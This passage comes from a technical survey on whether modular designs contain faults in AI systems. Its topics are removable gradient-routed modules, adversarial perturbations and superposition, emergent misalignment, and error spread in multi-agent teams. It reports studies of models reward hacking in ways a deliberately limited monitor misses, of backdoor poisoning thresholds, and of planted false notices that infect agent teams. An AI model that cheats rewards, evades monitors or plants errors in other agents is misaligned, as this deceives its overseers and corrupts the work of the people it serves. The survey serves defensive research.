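Cloud and colleagues saw something like this in a 303-million-parameter model. They confined learning about the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not confined learning about those words to it.

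Absorption seems to require that the parts work together during training. The researchers compared their method with DEMix, which trains one expert on labelled forest stories and another on everything else. Because the two experts are never active together, the forest expert cannot take over any of the learning from unlabelled forest stories. When labels were missing, deleting the forest expert did not remove the topic at all, so the stricter separation made removal worse.

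Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for absorption more directly in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and reserved some neurons and attention heads for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved parts. The share of information from these stories that leaked into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

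### One core and several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends gradient routing to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is meant for knowledge that can be useful or dangerous, such as virology. A company could train one model and switch on the virology module only for customers with a legitimate need.

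In every layer, GRAM adds small MLPs, one per topic, beside the usual large one. The output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the large MLP, the other $E_i$ are the topic modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The large MLP is always on, so $m_1=1$. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router that chooses modules for each token. During training, the label on the data sets the switches.

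| Training batch | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, and sometimes one randomly chosen module | All the active parts |
| Text labelled as topic $i$ | Core and module $i$ | Module $i$ always, the core with probability $p$ |
| Unlabelled text | Core and all modules | Everything |

The core here includes the large MLP, the attention heads and all other shared weights. To remove a topic when the model is in use, the operator sets $m_i$ to 0 in every layer. The module's weights still exist but contribute nothing to the residual stream. A developer who publishes the model could leave these weights out of the files.

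Roland and colleagues measured removal with a compute ratio. They trained an ordinary model on all the data and recorded how its loss on each topic fell during training. If $s(\ell)$ is the number of training steps this model needed to reach a loss of $\ell$, then

$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{s(\text{loss of the tested model})}{s(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}.$$

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000, its compute ratio is 0.60. Even a model trained on no virology papers scores above zero, because training on other English and biology texts helps it predict them.

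The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every size, GRAM's results were close to those of a model trained on filtered data. Removal also worked better in larger models, probably because they learn more topic-specific information. The evidence is weaker for the two largest sizes, because the researchers did only one run at each, and one of the 5-billion-parameter results was inconsistent with the others.

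The removed knowledge was also hard to bring back. In models with 800 million parameters, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed topic restored little more knowledge with GRAM than with filtering. The same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of a method that tried to erase the topic after ordinary training. LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model did about as well as GRAM.

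### When half the labels are missing

The methods diverged when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned from unlabelled virology papers as it did from any others. GRAM instead ran unlabelled text through the core and all the modules together, as in the last row of the table above.

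With all the modules switched off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed topics, while filtering and adapters both had 0.85. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the other two.

Absorption would explain this result, but the researchers did not test this directly. The experiment also favoured absorption because the labelled and unlabelled halves contained the same kinds of text. A module trained on thousands of labelled virology papers has already learned most of what it needs for the unlabelled ones.

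### Cheating that the monitor misses

A poisoner's examples would probably look less like the labelled data. The closest evidence comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which is about reward hacking. Reward hacking happens in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that finds a way to score well without doing the task will learn to cheat.

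Ward and colleagues added two adapters to a frozen model and used a monitor that they had deliberately limited to recognising one of three ways to cheat. Answers the monitor flagged were used to train only one adapter, while all other answers were used to train both. After training, the researchers deleted the adapter that had been trained on the flagged answers.

When the researchers used the monitor to penalise cheating, an 8-billion-parameter model stopped using the method the monitor recognised but cheated in another way on about 26% of problems. With gradient routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of problems during training but hardly cheated after the researchers deleted the adapter. A model trained without routing still cheated on about 22% of problems after they deleted an adapter from it.

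The model in this experiment never took up the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, which weakens the evidence that a removable part can absorb bad behaviour nobody has labelled. The model already had a method that earned full marks, so training put little pressure on it to explore others. That would not protect a model trained on a poisoned dataset, which contains the attacker's examples whatever the model does.

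Another experiment resembles poisoning more closely, because the model learned from fixed examples. Half of the examples used to train a 32-billion-parameter model involved cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. After the deletion, the model cheated on none of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. Under the same prompt, a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and one trained without routing cheated on about 80%.

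The researchers did only one training run per method and chose the labelled examples at random, so the unlabelled examples were again similar to the labelled ones. They also call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests, the two adapters did not show the clear difference in learning that Shilov and colleagues had found. They add that the method can fail if what the removable adapter learns from detected cheating does not carry over to undetected cheating.

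### From removable knowledge to removable backdoors

No one seems to have published a test of gradient routing on backdoors, so we can only infer whether GRAM could remove one. The answer probably depends on how the poisoned text is labelled.

Labelling text by its source is the most promising case. Suppose a developer distrusts a web forum and gives its text a separate module. Any poisoned posts on the forum then go to that module without anyone having to recognise them. With $p$ set to 0, they never change the core, so switching off the module should remove the backdoor, along with everything useful the model learned from the forum.

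GRAM's main experiments, on virology and the other real topics, instead set $p$ to 0.5, so about half of the labelled batches also changed the core. That is a reasonable compromise for knowledge. In a test on children's stories, raising $p$ from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

The same compromise could be a serious mistake for backdoors, because a small leak matters more when a few examples are enough to do harm. In Anthropic's poisoning experiments, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested. If the forum contained 500 such documents and $p$ were 0.5, about 250 of them would change the core. The comparison is rough, since the module would learn from the same documents and might absorb some of the effect.

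Poisoned text mistaken for general text is a worse problem, because it trains the core directly, so no module holds the backdoor. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a method that ties unwanted behaviour to a particular prompt instead of a removable part. Mixing bad examples into the supposedly clean ones made the behaviour appear much more often without the prompt, while treating clean examples as bad made comparatively little difference.

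If the poisoned text has no label, the module can capture the backdoor only through absorption, and a module for virology has probably learned nothing that helps with a secret trigger. In the toy model, this is the case where $b$ starts at 0 and the core ends up with half of the behaviour. Deleting the module would then weaken the signal, but what remains might still set off the backdoor if later layers respond once the signal passes a threshold.

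A developer could plant a few harmless backdoors, label their examples, and route them to one module in the hope that it would also absorb an unknown backdoor. This would probably catch some unknown backdoors and miss others, judging by the mixed results Bouger and colleagues had when they removed planted backdoors.

A test of any of these ideas would need a different measure. The compute ratio is based on average loss over ordinary text, which hardly ever contains the trigger, so a model could have a low ratio on every removed topic and still obey the trigger every time. The relevant figure is the attack success rate with the module switched off. (While the module is on, its backdoor could still change whole answers, like the one in the bank's adapter.)

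Further training could also undo the separation. Roland and colleagues do not know how GRAM interacts with instruction tuning or with training on human feedback, which companies normally do before releasing a model. If such training changes the core while a poisoned module is active, the core might learn some of the module's behaviour. The training might also weaken the backdoor, but past results make this hard to predict. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate an earlier study with two Llama models. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, how the researchers had implanted the backdoor, and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original study.

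A honeypot could perhaps supply the labels that gradient routing lacks. The training program could route the examples on which the honeypot does suspiciously well to a removable module instead of skipping them, so that an innocent example flagged by mistake would still teach the model something. Through absorption, the module might also capture what the model learns from similar poisoned examples that the honeypot missed. An attacker would respond by choosing a trigger that the lowest layers cannot recognise, and the module would then have no labelled examples of it to learn from.

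## Do modules stop adversarial perturbations and corrupted features?

Unlike a backdoor, an adversarial perturbation involves no poisoned part of the system to find or delete, so a modular design can help only by weakening the perturbation as it passes through.

### How a perturbation grows or shrinks

The gain of a module is the size of the change in its output divided by the size of the change in its input. The largest gain a module $f$ can have is its Lipschitz constant:

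$$L(f)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

In a chain, each module's output is the next one's input, so the constants multiply:

$$L(f_n\circ\cdots\circ f_1)\le L(f_n)\times\cdots\times L(f_1).$$

Suppose a perturbation of size 0.01 enters a chain of three modules, each with a gain of 2. The table shows how large the perturbation can be after each module, and how this changes if a designer replaces the middle module with an interface whose gain is 0.1.

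| Middle of the chain | After module 1 | After the middle | After module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module with gain 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Interface with gain 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| The same interface with a skip connection | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.044 |

A skip connection adds a module's input to its output. In the last row, the full 0.02 goes around the interface and is added to the 0.002 that went through it, so the final perturbation is eleven times as large as it would be without the skip connection. Every transformer layer has such a connection through the residual stream, so a layer with a very low gain doesn't block a perturbation.

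These figures are upper limits. Real perturbations often grow less, because the direction one module amplifies most may not be the one the next module amplifies most. But an attacker looks for perturbations that come close to the limit.

A low gain also doesn't help if it weakens the signal as much as the perturbation. Let the chain's output be the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that a perturbation can't change the answer if it is smaller than this lead divided by the Lipschitz constant. With a lead of 0.05 and a constant of 8, the safe limit is 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The interface reduces the constant to 0.4, but if it also shrinks the lead twentyfold, to 0.0025, the safe limit is still about 0.006. A useful interface has to suppress the perturbation and keep the signal, as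 the connector in Fortier and colleagues' speech pipeline roughly did when clean training made it discard most of the typewriter click.

An interface that passes on only a label can remove a small error or make it much larger. Suppose the middle module sends 1 if it receives a number above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the perturbation moves the number from 0.40 to 0.42, the label stays 0 and the error disappears. If it moves the number from 0.49 to 0.51, the label changes from 0 to 1, and the last module doubles this to an error of 2, which is 25 times as large as in the original chain.

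If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a push of 0.02 in a random direction changes the label 2% of the time. An attacker who chooses the direction changes the label 4% of the time, and one who also chooses the input can do so every time.

### Early hopes for sparse networks

Before researchers tested experts, several teams asked whether a network with fewer connections is harder to fool. Guo and colleagues proved that randomly deleting connections lowers an upper bound on the network's expected Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. Lowering this bound doesn't guarantee that the constant itself falls, but in their experiments moderate sparsity made non-linear networks more robust. Deleting too many connections made them less robust.

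Other results from the same year conflicted. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) report in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* that one team agreed with Guo and colleagues, while another found that robustness fell as sparsity rose. Madaan and colleagues measured how much each internal feature changed under attack, then removed the features that changed most. They reported better robustness than earlier methods, but they also trained the network on perturbed images, so the improvement can't all be attributed to pruning.

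Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer (2021), in *Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks*, trained 600 small networks to read handwritten digits, using 100 random patterns of connections. Denser networks tended to be less robust, but the correlations were weak, so it would be hard to base a defence on them. A sparse network also isn't necessarily modular, since its few connections can still link every part to every other part by a short path.

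### Robust experts and a router that overlooks them

A mixture of experts is sparse in another sense, because each input uses only some of the weights. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this sparsity makes image classifiers harder to fool. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on small photographs from 100 classes. Both networks consist of blocks of layers, with a skip connection around each block.

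In some versions, the researchers replaced a whole block with a set of experts, usually four, and a router. In others, they replaced a single layer inside a block. All the replacements were in the last two stages of the network. They trained each version in the ordinary way and also with adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images with the correct labels.

After ordinary training, adding experts improved results on attacked images little or not at all. After adversarial training, the best versions with experts were clearly more robust than the plain network and at least as accurate on ordinary images. Replacing one block near the end of the network with experts worked best, and replacing two didn't consistently help. Two experts per image worked better than one. Robustness improved with up to eight experts and then declined, perhaps because each expert was trained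 on too few images.

The separation between experts probably doesn't stop perturbations by itself, because it should then have helped after ordinary training too. More likely, the experts help a network make better use of adversarial training, though even that may depend on the design. Pavlitska and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which mixtures with much smaller experts responded to adversarial training about the same way ordinary networks do.

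The researchers also turned off the router and sent every image to the same expert. Some single experts did better on attacked images than the complete mixture. The most robust experts classified about 25% of attacked images correctly when the layer had 4 or 16 experts, and about 22% when it had 32. They beat the plain network by up to 7.5 percentage points but still misclassified most attacked images.

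These robust experts appeared only when training failed to spread the images among the experts. The router sent most images to a few of them, which therefore got most of the adversarial training. With a different training penalty, the router used the experts more evenly, and no single expert matched the whole mixture.

The router may itself be a weak point. Like the module that sends a label, it makes a discrete choice, so a small perturbation can replace one expert's output with another's. Pavlitska and colleagues cite an argument that mixtures can have smaller Lipschitz constants than ordinary networks. A smaller constant would help protect images far from the points where the router switches experts, but an attacker can aim for those points.

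### More features than dimensions

One explanation of why adversarial perturbations work is that features interfere with each other inside the network, which also bears on whether modules can keep their signals apart. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Superposition means fitting in the extra features by letting many of them share the same neurons. Their directions then can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere.

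If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), the activations are $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. A later part of the network that looks for feature $j$ reads

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because only a few features are active at once. But if 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, and an attacker increases each of them by 0.01, the reading for feature $j$ rises by $100\times0.01\times0.1=0.1$, ten times the change to any one of them.

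Superposition makes it harder to keep modules separate. Attention heads can use separate subspaces of the residual stream, but features can't all have separate subspaces if they outnumber the dimensions. Some modules will then unintentionally change what others read.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in small networks that had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence. When a network had fewer dimensions than classes, a standard attack found perturbations that closely matched the theory's predictions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

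In another test, one class was kept at right angles to all the others, which still overlapped one another. Attacks that turned one overlapping class into another did not affect the isolated class's inputs. This is containment between features, but it uses a whole dimension for one class.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition generally made toy networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They also studied ResNet-18 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features. In the last stage, an ordinary image activated about 126 features on average, while an image altered by a strong attack activated about 351. They argue that the damage builds up through the network because features wrongly activated in one layer can interfere with others in the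 next.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they could not test whether reducing it makes the network more robust. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled in a toy model as superposition formed, but cautions that a formula for these attacks doesn't show that superposition causes them.

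Stevinson and colleagues did find a clear effect in vision transformers. They squeezed the information for ten classes into a chosen number of dimensions just before the final decision. The correlation between the classes' overlaps and an attack's side effects on other classes was 0.89 with two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks can also be vulnerable for other reasons.

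### Why one attack can fool several models

Adversarial perturbations made for one model often fool another model trained separately. This is a serious problem for designs that rely on modules failing independently. If three image classifiers vote on each image, a single altered image might fool all three, which would be a common-mode failure.

Superposition offers an explanation. Features that often occur together would interfere often, so training tends to arrange them in ways that limit the interference. If the data has a strong pattern, different networks end up with nearly the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. The best attack depends on products such as $v_i\cdot(v_k-v_j)$, where $j$ is the correct class and $k$ is the attacker's. If a second network has the same directions rotated by $Q$, then

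$$(Qv_i)\cdot(Qv_k-Qv_j)=v_i\cdot(v_k-v_j),$$

so the same perturbation is the best attack on both.

Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data and measured how often an attack on one network also worked on another.

| How the classes' evidence occurs in the data | Attacks that transferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5 |
| In fixed pairs | 33 |
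| In a circular pattern, with neighbouring classes often together | 98 |

Real data has plenty of structure. In the vision transformers, the pattern of overlaps between classes was similar across training runs, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. For example, "cat" was consistently closer to "dog" than to less similar classes.

Training several copies from different random starting points therefore does little to make them independent if they all learn from similar data. Modules fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model probably share even more weaknesses, as the merged image classifiers in *BadMerging* did. Combining a camera with a radar is safer, because an altered image can't affect the radar.

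### Insecure code and advice to rob a bank

A perturbation gives features the wrong values for one input, whereas bad training can corrupt a feature for many inputs at once. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

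Wang and colleagues, who found the "toxic persona" feature, reproduced the effect and extended it to fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested ideas such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not cause misalignment.

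Changing very few weights is enough to produce the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter model with a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest rank possible. For a matrix as wide as that model's residual stream, such an adapter would hold 10,240 numbers. The forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that adapters attached to just one layer can also produce the effect. But adding a fixed vector derived from one of these adapters reproduced only part of it, so the adapter probably does more than push the model in one direction.

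The resulting behaviour depends partly on a few identifiable components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

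| Training data | Misaligned answers (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Five random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers stayed just as coherent. But the test used only nine questions, and the replacement never eliminated the misalignment. The fault is partly localized in these heads, but it affects answers to questions unrelated to the training data.

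### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training gives a model features for various kinds of character, and that bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting such features in misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

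Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the persona explanation is too general. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the average training question. Closer questions got more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the closer of any two questions always got the more malicious answer. The pattern did not appear consistently when they instead told a model to act evil. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that activations from before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned the answers will be afterwards.

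The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting bad advice as code, with the same content, reduced misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues also took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical model's misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction reduced them to 1.3%.

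This result limits what we can conclude from the three shared attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir trained their models only on advice, and Li and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of advice do have similar directions. Those heads may therefore matter much less in a model trained on insecure code.

The two explanations are easier to reconcile than Li and colleagues suggest. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona feature that responds more to questions that resemble the training data. That would also explain why a fine-tuned model behaves differently from one simply told to be evil.

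*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away the internal structures created by earlier safety training. The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* takes a related view. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, its replicated model said it would make kindness mandatory, which is odd but not malicious. Lost safety training can't fully explain the misalignment, though, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much of it when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

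The small size of adapters might be one cause of broad misalignment. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), a blog post from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that an adapter with few parameters can't learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, so training changes the model's general character instead. In tests of adapters with ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50. But the post describes the results as noisy, and misalignment persisted at high ranks, where this effect should be weak.

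Some of the basic findings are also less firm than they first seemed. In Nadaf's experiments, fine-tuning on insecure code produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and fine-tuning on the educational version produced 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of the original pattern. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw recovery after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

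If a shared persona feature causes the problem, giving each subject its own module won't contain it as long as all the modules read from the same residual stream. Li and colleagues found that questions far from the training data were less affected, which is a little more encouraging. A developer can measure that distance before fine-tuning and use it to decide which subjects need the most testing afterwards.

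## Do separate AI agents contain each other's errors?

In a team of language-model agents, the agents are the modules and their messages are the interfaces. Each agent does a lot of computation internally and sends the others perhaps a few hundred words, but one false sentence can mislead the agent that reads it.

A team's layout is the pattern of who reads whose messages:

- In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next, for example from a planner to a programmer to a reviewer.
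- In a star, a manager (the hub) gives tasks to the other agents (the leaves) and collects their results. The leaves don't read each other's messages.
- In a mesh, every agent reads everything.
- A flat layout usually means a team without a manager. In the study of faulty messages below, it means a chain with an extra link that takes evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision.

Agent teams tend to fail in different ways depending on their layout. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 851 records of agent teams at work in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*. Agents arranged in a chain tended to lose information along the way, those arranged in a star tended to have trouble checking results, and those sharing a pool of messages tended to drift from the task. In one team with a shared pool, a reviewer asked for tests of interrupted file transfers. The tester instead wrote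 tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them.

### One false notice in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents in six popular frameworks, planting an outdated but plausible notice about a data source in the instructions of one agent per team. They counted an agent as infected if it repeated the notice or relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent ended up infected in every run. In the sixth, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

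This test is hard for the agents because they have little reason to distrust their own instructions. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it hardly ever affected the final result, except in one setting where it did so 46.7% of the time. Presenting the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix raised the success rate to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI. The teams therefore usually contained crude errors but often failed to contain well-presented ones. Accidental errors may often be well presented too, since language models usually state their mistakes as fluently as their correct answers.

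### Why the hub is the most dangerous starting point

Xie and colleagues also model the spread mathematically. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the error at round $t$, and let $A$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and 0 elsewhere. In each round, an infected agent infects each of its readers with probability $\beta$, and corrections remove a share $\delta$ of the existing infection. While infection is still rare,

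$$s(t+1)\approx\big((1-\delta)I+\beta A\big)\,s(t),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $s(t)$ unchanged.

An eigenvector of $A$ is a pattern of infection across the agents that $A$ only scales, by a factor $\lambda$. Each round, the pattern is multiplied by $1-\delta+\beta\lambda$, so the pattern with the largest $\lambda$, the principal eigenvector, soon outgrows the others. When every link runs both ways, an error that starts at one agent contributes to this pattern in proportion to that agent's weight in it, so an error is most dangerous when it starts at the agent with the largest weight.

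For a star with one hub and four leaves, give the hub a weight of 2 and each leaf a weight of 1. The hub reads all four leaves, and each leaf reads only the hub, so

$$A\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1+1+1+1\\2\\2\\2\\2\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the principal eigenvector, with $\lambda=2$. An error that starts at the hub eventually becomes twice as large as one that starts at a leaf. Both grow if $2\beta>\delta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, $\delta$ is 0.1, and one agent has a 1% chance of starting with the error. After five rounds, the expected number of infected agents is 0.056 if that agent is the hub and 0.028 if it is a leaf.

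The measured gap was much larger than the model's predicted ratio of 2. In CrewAI, errors that started at the hub infected 100% of the team, compared with 15.9% for errors that started at a leaf. In LangGraph, the figures were 100% and 9.7%. One likely reason is that the model uses the same $\beta$ for every link, whereas a worker probably accepts its manager's instructions more readily than the manager accepts a worker's claims. If the links from the hub were 25 times as strong as those to it, the model would predict a ratio of 10. Such a hub limits the spread of errors from the leaves but spreads its own errors to the whole team.

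The eigenvalue test also fails for chains. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so every eigenvalue of $A$ is zero and the test predicts no growth. Yet in the two chain frameworks, the planted notice infected 89% and 100% of the agents. In a calibration test with a meaningless codeword, the researchers estimated $\beta$ at 0.92 for a five-agent chain. At that rate, an error in the first agent has about a 72% chance of passing through all four links ($0.92^4\approx0.72$), and it can ruin the final answer without multiplying.

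### Blocking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues put a program between the agents to contain errors without changing the layout. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns it to the sender for rewriting. It labels other new claims as unverified or, in the stricter modes, checks some or all of them against a knowledge base. The table gives average results for three frameworks under attack.

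| Defence | Final results without the error (%) | Usable results without the error (%) | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32 | 32 | 12,749 |
| Claim checking, fast mode | 89 | 88 | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, balanced mode | 93 | 91 | 30,844 |
| Claim checking, strict mode | 94 | 93 | 57,610 |
| Guard that checks whole messages | 79 | 11 | 19,902 |
| Guard that checks who may act next | 76 | 16 | 13,323 |

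The last two defences stopped many errors but usually stopped the work as well. Claim checking avoids this because it can remove one sentence and let the rest of the message through.

The program helped little when it checked claims but did not block any. In that mode, 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Even strict mode failed 23% of the time in LangGraph when the false claim looked like a security fix. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, so these results may be better than a company could expect in practice.

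### Lost and damaged messages

Messages can also go wrong by accident. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately lost, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones, while agents worked on 100 tasks such as fixing software and using websites. They compared three layouts:

- a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision agent
- a hierarchy in which a supervisor delegates to a worker and checks the result
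- the flat layout, which is the same chain with a direct link from the worker to the decision agent.

Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in failure. The flat teams still succeeded 53.0% of the time, while the chain and the hierarchy succeeded only 3.3% and 3.2%. For some tasks, a correct answer still counted as a failure if the supporting evidence was incomplete.

The researchers then compared 1,408 faulty cases that they had run with every layout and each of three models. Switching to the flat layout recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while changing the model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5%, because even a better model can't use evidence it doesn't receive.

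The extra link helped only when the fault came after the two paths separated. When the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, the flat layout raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When the fault occurred earlier, the gain was less than one point, because both paths depended on the same missing information.

A team of agents can sometimes recover from missing data by looking at the site again. In 110 runs of website administration tasks, the worker's view of a page failed to arrive. In 82 of those runs, the agents later received another table of data from the site, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which they received no other table all failed.

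Zhou and colleagues also tested a safeguard that checks the evidence and fetches it again if something is wrong. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with the safeguard when the fault corrupted the evidence.

| What the fault reached | Chain | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 18 | 18 |
| First delivery and the replacement | 0 | 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 | 0 |

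Recovery failed whenever the same fault affected every path. A second copy of corrupted evidence doesn't help either, so the safeguard has to get a fresh observation.

Faults that left a readable message were the hardest to notice. Where the records were complete, 20.7% of failures gave no immediate warning. That share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the evidence message never arrived. The flat layout prevented many of the obvious failures but few of the silent ones, which made up 51.6% of the failures that remained.

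### Measuring how each agent responds

A single $\beta$ hides the difference between an agent that corrects errors and one that repeats them. REPA, a method from Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measures each agent separately. The researchers run a team twice on the same question, once with an added error. Another language model scores how much the error changed each agent's input and output, using four categories such as factual errors and irrelevance. For each agent, they then fit

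$$x^{\text{in}}=A f,\qquad x^{\text{out}}=M x^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $f$ lists the changes in everything the agent receives. The matrix $A$ (different from the matrix of links above) describes how these changes combine into a change in the agent's input, and $M$ describes how the agent responds. REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by combining these matrices in the order the agents run.

Suppose three agents work in a chain and there is only one kind of error. The first agent passes on 90% of an error, the second 40%, and the third 100%, so the final answer contains $0.9\times0.4\times1=0.36$ of the original error. If the third agent also reads the first one's message directly and gives both messages equal weight, the result is $0.5\times0.36+0.5\times0.9=0.63$. Part of the error now bypasses the second agent, which would have corrected most of it, much as a skip connection bypasses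 a layer with low gain. Extra links, which help when a message is lost or damaged on the way, can therefore do harm when the sender is wrong.

On new questions, REPA ranked situations by how strongly the team would respond to an error, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 for three base models. The best simpler method, which predicted the final change directly from the original error, scored 0.36 to 0.58. Measuring the agents in between clearly improves the ranking. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Its rank correlation also varied more across ten subject areas, from 0.50 to 0.93.

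REPA can help a developer decide which part of a team to protect, but it can't reliably predict how much damage an error will do. In one test, the researchers disabled an agent's normal function, then restored the original instructions of one agent they had chosen using a related diagnostic. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%.

### What plain text lets through

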